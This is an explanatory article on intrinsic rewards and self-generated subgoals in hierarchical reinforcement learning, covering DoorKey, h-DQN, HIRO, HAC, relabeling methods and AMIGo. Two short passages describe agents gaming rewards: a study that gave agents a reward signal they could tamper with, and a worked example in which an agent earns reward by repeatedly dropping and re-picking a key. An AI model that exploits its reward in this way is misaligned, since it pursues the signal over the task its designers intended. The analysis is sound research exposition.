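# Intrinsic Rewards for Self-Generated Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning, and How to Test Whether the Subgoals Help

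## Subgoals, intrinsic rewards and the problem of sparse reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. It works well when rewards are frequent, but many tasks give a reward only on completion. An agent that starts out acting at random may never complete such a task, which leaves it with nothing to learn from. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse. One remedy is to break the task into subgoals and have the agent give itself a reward for reaching each one. In some designs the agent also chooses the subgoals. Whether this helps depends on which subgoals it chooses and how it combines their rewards with the task reward. Poor choices can make the agent perform worse than it would without subgoals.

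### States, actions and returns

At each time step the agent observes a state, which describes the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then produces a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of methods that divide tasks into parts, define the quantity the agent tries to maximize, the discounted return from time *t*, in the standard way:

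$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 on the seventeenth step is worth about 0.85 at the start with γ = 0.99, and about 0.19 with γ = 0.9.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. Many algorithms estimate a slightly finer quantity, *Q(s, a)*, the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. Q-learning, the best-known of them, corrects this estimate after every single step:

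$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a), \qquad Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha \delta$$

Here *r* is the reward just received and *s′* is the next state. The error δ is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on that reward and the best value available from *s′*. The step size α sets how much of that difference each update removes.

The update also shows why sparse reward slows learning. If every estimate starts at zero, the error δ stays at zero and no estimate changes until the agent receives a nonzero reward. When the agent first reaches the goal, only the estimate for the last step changes. The estimate for the step before it can change only on a later visit. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which several of the experiments below use, adjusts the policy directly and spreads credit over many steps at once, but it also needs some reward to distinguish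 good actions from bad ones.

### DoorKey and the odds of random search

Door Key, one of the most widely used tasks in the MiniGrid library of grid worlds, illustrates the difficulty. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green square. It has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and "done". It doesn't need "drop" or "done" to solve the task. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes the 8×8 version, in which a wall splits the grid into two rooms and the positions of the wall, door, key, agent and goal vary from episode to episode. Because the layout varies, the agent cannot simply memorize a route.

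The agent receives a reward only if it reaches the goal. That reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and the 8×8 version allows 640 steps. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) calculates that an 18-step route gives a reward of 0.9747 and a 28-step route gives 0.9606, so the reward depends much more on reaching the goal than on which of these routes the agent takes.

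In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) computed the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts. These solutions ranged from 9 to 26 steps, with a median of 17. An agent that picks uniformly at random among seven actions has a one in 7¹⁷ chance, or about one in 230 trillion, of producing a particular 17-step sequence.

That figure is much too pessimistic for DoorKey, because an episode runs for up to 640 steps and very many indirect sequences of actions also reach the goal. It is about right for some other environments. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) bases a proof on the worst of these, in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state and exactly one sequence earns a reward. Each failed episode rules out one sequence and gives no information about the rest, so any algorithm must try about half of them to have an even chance of success.

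Agents that failed to learn DoorKey give a better estimate for it. Metoyer trained 80 agents with a reward signal they could tamper with. Nearly all failed, and their policies stayed close to uniform, so they are a reasonable stand-in for a truly random policy, which Metoyer did not measure. They picked up the key in 73–92% of episodes and opened the door in 14–17%. In the two settings where policies were closest to uniform, the typical agent reached the goal in 2–3% of episodes. At that rate, one success takes around 40 episodes of 640 steps, or about 25,000 steps. Across all 80 runs, the median agent first reached the goal at step 27,344, and one never reached it in two million steps.

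The reward in DoorKey is rare but reachable. PPO agents trained on the task reward alone solved the task in 11 of Metoyer's 20 runs, but in none of 20 when Metoyer switched off a routine rescaling of the learning signal. A shorter time limit makes the reward much rarer. In a simpler MiniGrid task that ends when the door opens, the random agent in *From Actions to Words* (2025) had a success rate of 0.00 in episodes averaging 70 steps.

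The drop from key to door to goal is also the argument for subgoals. An agent rewarded for picking up the key would get a signal in most episodes from the first minutes of training. The argument is stronger for longer chains of dependent steps. In *On the Complexity of Exploration in Goal-Driven Navigation*, Al-Shedivat, Lee and colleagues (2018) built rooms similar to DoorKey and computed the expected time for a random walk over the subgoals, rather than over the grid, to reach the exit. It was 8.4 with one key and one door, and 27.5 with three of each in a chain. Adding an action that drops the key, which no solution needs, raised these times to 16.5 and 82.5.

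The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the standard hard case for exploration, has the same structure on a larger scale. The player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of ladders, ropes and deadly obstacles, collecting keys that open doors. The player earns the first points only on reaching the first key, which takes a long run of correct moves. Al-Shedivat and colleagues cite the game as an environment that an agent can solve only through intermediate goals.

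### Subgoals, options, managers and workers

A subgoal is a state or condition that the agent tries to reach on the way to the end goal, such as holding the key or standing in the open doorway. A subgoal is self-generated if the agent or a learned part of it picks the subgoal, and the part that picks it is called the proposer. A flat agent has no subgoals and uses one policy to choose a basic action at every step.

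To pursue a subgoal, the agent needs a way of behaving that lasts more than one step. The usual formalism is the option, which consists of the states in which it may begin, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. An option for fetching the key in DoorKey could begin whenever the agent's hands are empty and stop once it holds the key. Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, compare an option to a subroutine but warn that it is not a fixed sequence of actions. Its policy chooses each action based on the current state, which is necessary if the key's location changes every episode.

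Having a separate option for each subgoal becomes unwieldy when there are many subgoals. A goal-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the subgoal as an extra input, so a single network can steer the agent to the key or the door depending on which subgoal it receives. Such a policy often serves as the worker in a two-level agent, where a higher-level policy called the manager sets a subgoal, waits while the worker acts, and then sets another. Klissarov and colleagues trace the terms "manager" and "worker" to work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in 1993, in which managers also rewarded workers for reaching the subgoals.

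Subgoals can shorten the search. Suppose a manager chooses among three subgoals (hold the key, open the door, stand on the green square) and must make three choices in the right order. It has 27 possible subgoal sequences to search, instead of 7¹⁷ action sequences. But this counts only the manager's decisions. The worker still has to learn how to reach each subgoal, and a person or an algorithm has to supply useful subgoals in the first place.

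### Task reward and intrinsic reward

The task reward, which many papers call the extrinsic reward, is the reward the designer sets for the end goal. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes for itself. The terms come from psychology, where extrinsic motivation means doing something for an outcome, such as a prize, and intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is enjoyable in itself.

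Barto and colleagues brought the contrast into reinforcement learning by criticizing the normal practice of writing a new reward function for each problem. For backgammon, a designer might give the agent 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but other problems sometimes need a function that takes considerable ingenuity to write. An animal, by contrast, has a motivational system that serves it across many problems. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) aimed for an artificial system of that sort, which "should not have to be redesigned for different problems", in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper that includes the algorithm.

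In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek distinguished extrinsic from intrinsic reward by the function that produces it. Extrinsic reward comes from a problem-specific function, which a designer writes to get one problem solved, while intrinsic reward comes from a problem-independent function, which should make learning easier across a wide class of problems. The reward's origin cannot separate the two kinds, because an animal's brain generates all of its rewards, including its response to food or praise. Barto and colleagues noted that all reward is intrinsic in this sense.

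Later work uses "intrinsic" more loosely, and the two ways of distinguishing intrinsic from extrinsic rewards do not always agree. If a designer programs a DoorKey agent to reward itself for picking up keys, the reward is intrinsic in the sense that the agent computes it, but it is useless in a world without keys. A novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching states that are new or hard to predict, is much closer to what Barto and Şimşek had in mind.

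Barto and Şimşek tested their method in a simulated playroom with a light switch, music buttons, a ball, a bell and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on, which takes 14 actions from the starting state. The first time the agent caused a change in light or sound, it began to learn an option for causing that change again. It also received an intrinsic reward in proportion to its error in predicting the event, so that the reward would fade with practice. Barto and Şimşek gave a task reward for the monkey's cry and compared three agents: one with basic actions only, one that also learned options, and one that learned options and received the intrinsic reward. Learning options helped a great deal, but the intrinsic reward added nothing. Weighting it heavily slowed learning, because the agent went on valuing certain actions long after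 the reward for them had disappeared.

### Three choices in every design

Anyone designing an agent that rewards itself for subgoals must decide what proposes the subgoals, what counts as progress toward them, and how the resulting reward combines with the task reward.

The proposer may be a designer who writes a list, a manager that learns from the task reward which subgoals are useful, a separate network with its own training objective, or a language model. In the playroom, the designers decided that changes in light and sound mattered, while the agent's own experience determined which of those changes became skills, and when.

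The simplest way to define progress is to give the agent 1 when it holds the key and 0 otherwise, but this leaves the worker with a sparse-reward problem of its own, though a smaller one. Rewarding each step closer to the key gives more frequent guidance, but it requires a measure of distance, and straight-line distance is misleading when there is a wall in between. There also needs to be a rule for whether the agent can earn the same reward repeatedly. Each extra step in DoorKey lowers the final reward by 0.9/640, or about 0.0014, so dropping the key and picking it up again lowers it by about 0.0028. Ignoring discounting, a bonus of only 0.01 for every pick-up would therefore let the agent gain reward by doing this over and over.

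The agent can add the intrinsic reward to the task reward, usually with a weight on the intrinsic part, and train one policy on the sum. Potential-based shaping is a form of this that leaves the best policies unchanged under certain conditions. Alternatively, the worker can learn from the subgoal reward alone while the manager learns from the task reward. Barto and Şimşek also describe a pseudo-reward, which trains an option's policy but does not directly influence what the agent chooses to do.

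An experiment by Al-Shedivat and colleagues in their rooms environment suggests that the choice can matter more than the subgoals themselves. They compared four agents, all trained with PPO for ten million steps. The first received only the task reward of 1 at the exit. The second also received 1 for every key and door. The third received only the task reward, but its input included the current subgoal. The fourth was a worker that received the current subgoal as input and learned only from the reward for reaching it. The table gives the average success rate over the last ten training episodes.

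| Agent | One key and door | Two in a chain | Three in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 56.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Task reward plus bonuses | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Task reward, subgoal as input | 23.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Worker paid per subgoal | 74.9% | 60.8% | 19.0% |

Rewards for the same keys and doors made the worker the best agent but made the flat agent with bonuses the worst in the easiest rooms. Al-Shedivat and colleagues do not isolate the cause, and five runs per cell is a small sample. A fixed manager took the subgoals from a correct map of which key opens which door, so they were not self-generated. Since that manager learned nothing, the worker's advantage must come from knowing the current subgoal and being rewarded specifically for reaching it, rather than from any skill in choosing subgoals.

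### What it means for subgoals to help

A claim that subgoals help can mean that the agent learns faster, performs better in the end, or learns something useful for other tasks. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

An agent learns faster, or is more sample-efficient, when it needs less interaction to reach a given level of performance. In Metoyer's experiments on KeyCorridor, a MiniGrid task with a key, a locked door and a ball to fetch, every run solved the task with or without intrinsic rewards for new views, picking up the key and opening the door. The intrinsic rewards improved only speed: the median run first solved the task after 137,000 to 202,000 steps with them, depending on a setting of the reward, and after 258,000 with the task reward alone. In DoorKey, the same kind of reward, in its best settings, improved performance at the end of a fixed budget, raising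 the number of runs that solved the task from 11 of 20 to all 20.

There would be less reason to expect such a gain if training were unlimited. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, basic actions alone can always express an optimal policy, but an agent restricted to a fixed set of options may be unable to follow one. For example, a fixed skill for opening doors fails on a door that sticks and has to be pushed and jiggled. Their survey describes options as typically giving faster learning but somewhat worse final performance. An agent that has to find its own subgoals may not even learn faster, because discovering them can take more experience and computation than a flat agent would need to solve the task.

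Reusing skills is one way to make up for the extra training they require. If an agent will face many tasks with doors, learning to open them can help with all of those tasks, and a comparison on a single task will miss that benefit. Barto and Şimşek made this point about their own disappointing result. Intrinsic reward is meant to build skills for future problems, and they expected it to hurt performance on the current one. That is a fair defense, but it needs its own evidence from an experiment that transfers the skills to new tasks and counts the training used to acquire them.

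## A manager that sets subgoals for a worker: h-DQN and HIRO

In the rooms experiment by Al-Shedivat and colleagues, the worker's manager followed a correct map of keys and doors. Most tasks come without such a map, so the manager has to learn which subgoals to set. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) introduced h-DQN, an influential early system of this kind, and tested it on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the values *Q(s, a)*, in this case from the game's pixels. h-DQN has two, one for the manager and one for the worker.

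### How h-DQN works

At the start of an episode, the manager observes the state and picks a subgoal from a set of candidates. The worker receives the state and the subgoal, and chooses a basic action. After each action, a component called the internal critic checks whether the agent has reached the subgoal, and gives the worker an intrinsic reward if it has. The worker keeps acting until it reaches the subgoal or the episode ends. If the episode is still running, the manager picks another subgoal.

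The worker learns only from the critic's reward, and the manager learns only from the task reward. Each uses a version of the Q-learning update, with these targets:

$$y_{\text{worker}} = r^{\text{int}} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_1(s', a'; g), \qquad y_{\text{manager}} = F + \gamma \max_{g'} Q_2(s_{t+N}, g')$$

Here *g* is the current subgoal, *r*<sup>int</sup> is the critic's reward, and *F* is the total task reward the agent collected during the *N* steps it spent on *g*. The manager's update covers all *N* steps at once. If fetching a key takes 100 steps, a single update can carry the key's value back to the state where the manager chose the key as its subgoal, instead of moving it back one step at a time.

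Both levels also explore. The manager starts by choosing subgoals entirely at random and gradually relies more on its estimates. The worker keeps a separate exploration rate for each subgoal, which falls as its success rate at that subgoal rises.

Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the idea, without neural networks, on a chain of six states. The agent starts in the second state, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. The reward is 1 if the agent has visited the sixth state and 0.01 otherwise. Moving left always works, but an attempt to move right succeeds only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. Ordinary Q-learning learned to go straight to the first state for a reward of 0.01. The two-level agent, which could choose any state as a subgoal, averaged about 0.13. The highest possible average is about 0.21, because even an agent that always tries to move right reaches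 the sixth state only one time in five.

### Montezuma's Revenge

For the Atari game, Kulkarni and colleagues wrote a custom object detector that supplied candidate objects, such as the key, the ladders and the doors. Each subgoal was for the explorer to reach one of these objects. The worker saw the last four frames of the game plus an image mask that marked the object's location.

For about the first 2.3 million training steps, the manager chose subgoals at random while the worker learned to reach them. Both then learned together for another 2 million steps. The worker first learned to reach easy targets, such as the middle ladder, and the manager came to choose the key and the bottom ladders more often. By the end, the agent earned around 400 points per episode, 100 for the key and 300 for opening a door. DQN had scored 0 on the game, and the best earlier deep learning system that Kulkarni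 and colleagues cite had averaged 4.16.

The score is of historical interest now, since it covers only the first room of a large game. The candidate subgoals were in effect hand-picked, because people decided that objects mattered and built a detector to find them in this particular game. Kulkarni and colleagues did not test a flat agent with access to the same objects, so their result doesn't show how much the hierarchy contributed to the score and how much the detector did. They listed automatic object discovery among the missing pieces.

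### Finding subgoals in the agent's own experience

Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, kept the manager and worker of h-DQN but drew the candidate subgoals from the record of recent steps that the agent already stores for learning. Their method searches that record for anomalies, which are steps that brought an unusually large reward or on which the screen changed abruptly, as it does when the explorer enters a new room. The state just after each anomaly becomes a subgoal. The method also uses K-means clustering, a standard algorithm, to divide the states into *K* groups of similar states, and the center of each group becomes a subgoal too.

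They tried this in a grid of four rooms, where the agent earned 10 for reaching a key and another 40 for then reaching a lock. With *K* = 4, which they chose because they knew the layout, the groups roughly matched the rooms. With *K* = 6 or 8, some rooms split into several groups, but the agent learned equally well. After about 40,000 episodes it solved the task every time, while a flat agent got stuck around the key.

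This comparison favors the two-level agent because the state did not show whether the agent was holding the key. The flat agent therefore could not distinguish the first half of the task from the second. In the two-level agent, the current subgoal served as a memory, because the manager switched to a new one once the agent had the key. Rafati and Noelle reasonably present this as an advantage of their design, but it means that the experiment provides little evidence about the quality of the subgoals themselves. A flat agent with one extra input showing whether it had the key would have been a better control.

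Searching for unusual rewards also works only if the agent has already come across the reward. A random walk can find the reward in a small grid, but DQN never found the key in Montezuma's Revenge. Rafati and Noelle therefore first had the worker spend 2.5 million steps practicing reaching locations chosen by a custom edge detector, assuming that edges tend to mark objects. The search through experience, repeated every 100,000 steps, then picked out the key, doors, ladders and rope. After about 2 million further steps, the agent regularly collected the same 400 points as h-DQN. The designers no longer had to supply the final list of objects, but they still had to supply a rule for where to look first.

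### HIRO: a target state every *c* steps

HIRO does away with the list of candidates. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for simulated robots, whose state is a list of numbers that includes position, orientation and joint angles. Every *c* steps, the manager outputs a list of numbers of its own, *g*, which specifies how those parts of the state should change over the next *c* steps. The target is the current state plus *g*, so any state within a preset range can be a subgoal. The worker's reward on each step is the negative of the straight-line distance that remains:

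$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

Between the manager's decisions, a fixed rule updates the subgoal to *g*<sub>t+1</sub> = *s*<sub>t</sub> + *g*<sub>t</sub> − *s*<sub>t+1</sub>. This keeps the target in the same place while the robot moves.

Suppose the robot stands at (0, 0), the manager outputs (4, 3), and only the position on the floor matters. The target is 5 units away. If the robot moves to (1, 0), the remaining displacement is (3, 3) and the reward is −√18, or about −4.24. If it then moves to (2, 1), the remaining displacement is (2, 2) and the reward is about −2.83. If it had stayed at the start, the reward would have been −5 on each step, and if it had stepped back to (−1, 0), the reward would have been about −5.83. The worker therefore gets useful feedback from its first step, whereas h-DQN's critic gives a reward only on arrival. However, straight-line distance ignores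 walls, so the manager has to place targets that the robot can approach more or less directly.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a four-legged robot called the ant. In Ant Maze, the ant has to walk through a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, a movable block stands in front of the target, and walking straight ahead pushes the block into the ant's path, so the ant has to go around and push it aside. In Ant Fall, the ant has to push a block into a chasm to use as a bridge. The task reward in all three is the negative distance to the target at every step. This reward is dense but misleading, because the ant has to move away from the target before it can get there.

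Nachum and colleagues report success rates of 99% in Ant Maze, 92% in Ant Push and 66% in Ant Fall, using the best policy from each run of 10 million steps and averaging over ten seeds. A flat agent made almost no progress, but that comparison does not show which part of the hierarchy was responsible. The choice of target mattered a great deal. A variant that set targets in a learned representation, as an earlier manager-worker system called FeUdal Networks did, failed completely on all three tasks. Nachum and colleagues think this is because raw states give the worker a meaningful reward before the agent has learned anything else.

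### Why the two levels disrupt each other

A manager acts by setting subgoals, and the result of each action depends on the worker. Early in training, the subgoal (4, 3) might get the ant only as far as (1, 1). A million steps later, the same subgoal from the same place might take it all the way. Researchers call this nonstationarity, meaning that the same action in the same state has different consequences as training proceeds. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* that the worker's random exploration adds to the problem. The manager also disrupts the worker's learning. Srivastava and Jerath (2026) note in *S3* that the worker has to learn to reach subgoals while the manager keeps changing which ones it assigns.

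This problem is worse for agents that reuse old experience. h-DQN and HIRO both store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them many times, so they need much less interaction with the environment. But the manager's old records describe what an earlier worker did. If a record shows that the subgoal (4, 3) led to (1, 1) and a poor task reward, the manager learns to avoid (4, 3), even though it may now be an excellent choice.

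One solution is to train the worker first. h-DQN does this in part, since its worker practices for 2.3 million steps before the manager starts to learn. Nachum and colleagues tried a stricter version, training the worker on random targets for 2 million steps and then freezing it. This beat HIRO at Ant Gather, where the ant collects apples and avoids bombs. It did worse than HIRO in the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needs different skills at different stages and benefits from continuing to learn as the ant reaches new places.

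### Relabeling old subgoals

HIRO instead edits the old records. For each one, it looks for a subgoal that would make the current worker behave as the earlier worker did. If *a*<sub>i</sub> are the recorded actions and μ(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *g̃*<sub>i</sub>) is the action the current worker would choose for a candidate subgoal *g̃*, HIRO picks the candidate that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde{g}_i) \rVert_2^2$$

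HIRO considers ten candidates: the original subgoal, the displacement that actually occurred, and eight random points around that displacement. In the example, these are (4, 3), (1, 1) and eight points near (1, 1). If the current worker would move its legs most like the recorded movements when given (1.2, 0.9), the record changes from "(4, 3) led to (1, 1)" to "(1.2, 0.9) led to (1, 1)". The task reward and the final state don't change. Nachum and colleagues found that HIRO could do quite well without this correction, but that the correction helped significantly in Ant Push and Ant Fall.

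Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which Levy and colleagues developed independently at about the same time, uses a simpler rule. It replaces the subgoal with the state the agent reached, so the record becomes "(1, 1) led to (1, 1)". A perfect worker would have produced the same record if the manager had set (1, 1) as the subgoal. The manager therefore learns as though its worker were already perfect, and because a perfect worker does not change, this removes the nonstationarity from the manager's data. The manager gets −1 for each subgoal it uses and 0 once the agent reaches the end goal, which favors short sequences of subgoals.

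HAC also rewrites end goals. After a failed attempt, it copies the records and replaces the end goal in the copies with a state the agent reached, so every attempt yields at least one example of success. This technique, Hindsight Experience Replay, predates HAC, and Levy and colleagues extended it to every level of the hierarchy. In all of their tasks, three-level agents outperformed two-level agents, which outperformed flat agents.

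Comparisons differ on which kind of relabeling works better. In experiments by Levy and colleagues, HAC with two levels clearly outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. But HIRO does not rewrite end goals, so the two systems differed in more than how they relabeled subgoals. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the relabeling methods themselves on a U-shaped ant maze, over five runs. Both sped up learning compared with no relabeling, and HIRO-style relabeling did better than HAC-style relabeling.

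Recent work has found a weakness in each. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, observe that HAC's substitution is valid only if the manager's reward does not depend on the route. Two workers might reach the same place after collecting task rewards of 1 and 10, but their records would look the same if they contained only the destination. HIRO keeps the rewards, but after it relabels a record, the manager learns about the new subgoal and gets no direct information about the one it originally chose.

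Their alternative learns values at every basic step. Let *V*<sub>k</sub>(*s*, *g*) be the task return the agent can expect if the worker pursues *g* for *k* more steps and the manager then takes over as usual. After one action, with reward *r* and next state *s′*, the target is

$$r + V_{k-1}(s', g') \ \text{ if } k > 1, \qquad r + \gamma V_c(s', g_{\text{new}}) \ \text{ if } k = 1$$

where *g′* is the same destination as seen from *s′* and *g*<sub>new</sub> is the manager's next choice. The update depends on how the environment responds to a particular action, and that response stays the same no matter which worker took the action or why. An old step can therefore help to evaluate any subgoal under the current worker, provided that the stored data cover the actions the current worker would take.

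The full method gives 95% of the weight to relabeled returns over many steps and 5% to these one-step targets. In Ant Fall, after 10 million steps and over five seeds, it succeeded 32.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's own run of HIRO. Dropping the one-step targets reduced success by about 19 percentage points. In Ant Push, the full method succeeded 14.0% of the time and HIRO 0.0%, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

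These numbers are far below the 66% and 92% in the original 2018 HIRO paper. The two sets are not directly comparable, because the original figures come from the best policy found during each run. The size of the gap still suggests that HIRO's performance depends heavily on implementation and on how researchers measure success. This is a reason to distrust comparisons that copy another method's score from an earlier paper.

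Other researchers have changed how the manager represents possible subgoals while the worker is still learning. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals*, generate subgoals with a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, along with a statistical method that estimates how uncertain each subgoal is. They report better sample efficiency and performance than earlier hierarchical methods on robot control benchmarks. The mismatch also appears in robots that learn by imitation if each level trains separately on a fixed set of demonstrations. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) lets the two levels act together, keeps the successful attempts and retrains both levels on them, so the planner learns from subgoals the controller has reached. Klissarov and colleagues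 still list nonstationarity among the challenges for the field.

### Subgoals the worker cannot reach

HAC's relabeling creates a second problem. The relabeled records contain only subgoals that the agent reached, so the manager has no data on what happens when it sets one that is too far away. Its neural network still estimates a value for those distant states, and nothing in the data corrects the estimate if it is too high. When Levy and colleagues trained HAC on relabeled records alone, the managers always learned to set unrealistic subgoals, which had high estimated values.

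Their solution was to test some of the subgoals. In 30% of cases, the worker pursues the subgoal without random exploration, and if it fails within *H* steps, the manager receives a penalty of −*H*. With *H* = 10, as in their three-level robots, the penalty for one failed test equals the total penalty for ten ordinary subgoals. Levy and colleagues also tried penalizing every miss, even when the worker was exploring at random. That performed significantly worse, probably because it pushed the manager toward very close subgoals, which are safe but require a longer sequence to reach the goal.

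Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, argue that many later systems still have this flaw. If a manager sets an impossible subgoal and the records are changed to show that it chose the point the agent reached, the manager doesn't learn to stop setting impossible subgoals. Their system never rewrites a failure as a success. When the worker misses a subgoal, the manager gets no reward and the episode ends, so it also loses all later reward. The system separately records the last waypoint the worker reached, so the manager still gets credit for partial progress. Because harsh penalties make a manager cautious, as they did in HAC, a second policy sends the agent to places it has rarely visited.

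In the hardest of their ant mazes, the ant has to collect two keys before it goes to the exit. After about 3 million steps, the agent completed this task with three subgoals, one for each key and one for the exit. When Hwang and colleagues put hindsight relabeling back at the manager's level, the agent failed to learn the task, which is good evidence against relabeling in this design. The system's lead over HIRO and other rivals is harder to interpret, because Hwang and colleagues used the best settings from their own tuning experiments and ran the rivals with their authors' implementations. The designer also helps the agent by giving it the space of possible positions in advance and including the keys it holds in its state.

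Srivastava and Jerath reward the manager for choosing subgoals with predictable results. A worker might get through a narrow doorway on only some attempts, for example, but nearly always reach a nearby junction. Their system trains a network to predict where the worker will be after *c* steps, given the subgoal, and penalizes the manager when the predictions are widely spread. Over five seeds and 5 million steps per run, they report better results than HIRO on the ant tasks. They expect less benefit in environments without bottlenecks. A subgoal close to the agent's current position may also be very predictable but achieve nothing, so the task reward still has to determine where the agent should go.

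### Options that shrink or grow

Some systems also learn when each subgoal or skill should end. The best-known, option-critic (2017), learns a set of options, including their stopping rules, from the task reward alone. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two ways these options can degenerate, both of which leave a flat agent with extra components. The options may shrink until each lasts for a single action, so that choosing an option is the same as choosing an action. Or one option may grow until it never stops and covers the whole task.

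The task reward does little to prevent this, because a flat policy can already be optimal. Nachum and colleagues call extra training terms essential in practice for keeping options distinct and long enough to be useful. They also tried several versions of option-critic on the ant tasks and could not get any of them to work reasonably, which they attribute mainly to the lack of a separate reward for the lower level. HIRO avoids both kinds of collapse by design, because its manager sets a new subgoal every *c* steps. This fixed timing cannot adapt when a worker reaches its subgoal early and has to wait for the next one, or when it is nearly there and gets a new one anyway.

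The main argument for option-critic was that performance improves with more options. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, found that this improvement did not come from useful long-lasting skills. They show that when the stopping rule and the policy that picks options use the same value estimates, the rule stops the option at every step. When they forced every option to stop after one step, performance still rose with the number of options, so the learned stopping rule could not be the source of the gain.

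Liu and Jing found that the cause was a lack of exploration. Inside an option, the agent tends to settle on the first action that looks good in a given state and never tries another. In a typical option, this had happened in three fifths of the states. Adding options reduced the chance that all of them were stuck on one action in a given state from 59% to 4%, although no single option improved. When Liu and Jing restored exploration, one option was enough to solve the task. An experiment in which more options lead to better results therefore needs a control with a single policy that explores properly. Without it, researchers may credit the hierarchy for an improvement that better exploration alone would produce.

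## A proposer rewarded for setting goals of the right difficulty: AMIGo

The managers in h-DQN and HIRO use the task reward to learn which subgoals to set, so they have little to learn from when that reward is sparse. One solution is to give the proposer its own reward, available from the first episode. In *Learning with AMIGo*, Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) rewarded the proposer for choosing goals that the agent can reach, but not too quickly, so the goals have to get harder as the agent improves. The weakness is that a goal can be the right difficulty for the agent and still be useless for the task.

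### The teacher's reward

AMIGo (Adversarially Motivated Intrinsic Goals) consists of two neural networks, a teacher that proposes goals and a student that acts. In MiniGrid, the teacher picks a tile on the grid, and the student has to change what is on that tile before the episode ends, for example by stepping onto it, picking up a key there or opening a door there. When the student succeeds, it receives an intrinsic reward and the teacher picks another tile. The intrinsic reward uses the same formula as MiniGrid's task reward, so it is slightly larger when the student reaches the goal quickly. The student trains on the sum of the intrinsic and task rewards.

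The teacher's reward depends on how many steps the student needed:

$$r_{\text{teacher}} = \begin{cases} +0.7 & \text{if the student reaches the goal in } T \text{ steps or more} \\ -0.3 & \text{if the student reaches it sooner, or never} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the threshold *T* is 5 steps. The teacher first picks a tile next to the student, who reaches it in 2 steps, and the teacher loses 0.3. It then picks a tile behind a locked door, which the student never reaches, and the teacher loses another 0.3. Next it picks a key across the room, which the student reaches in 9 steps, and the teacher gains 0.7. If *p* is the chance that the student reaches a goal in *T* steps or more, the teacher's average reward is *p* − 0.3, which is positive only when *p* is above 30%.

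The threshold rises by 1 whenever the student has reached ten goals in a row in more than *T* steps each. The proposer therefore stops being rewarded for choosing the key across the room once *T* reaches 10, or earlier if the student finds a route of 4 steps. Campero and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which also produced harder goals over time, but they had to choose its value for each environment.

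The number of steps is only a rough measure of difficulty. The student may take 20 steps to reach a tile at the far end of an empty corridor and learn nothing new, yet the teacher earns 0.7 for proposing that tile as long as *T* is 20 or less.

The teacher's reward also has two terms that don't depend on the student's effort. First, the teacher receives the task reward whenever the student completes the task, even if the current goal was something else. Without this term, the task goal would become too easy once the student had mastered the task, and the teacher would earn more by steering the student away from it. Second, the teacher earns a bonus for picking tiles whose contents change from one episode to the next. In MiniGrid, the outer walls stay in place while keys, doors and balls change position between episodes, so this bonus favors tiles with objects on them.

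### Results on MiniGrid

Campero and colleagues tested AMIGo on three versions each of KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. In the hardest ObstructedMaze, the agent usually has to open a chest to find the key it needs. The table gives the task reward at the end of training, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | KeyCorridor: easiest | Middle | Hardest | ObstructedMaze: easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
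| AMIGo | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| RND | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0 |
| RIDE | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0 |
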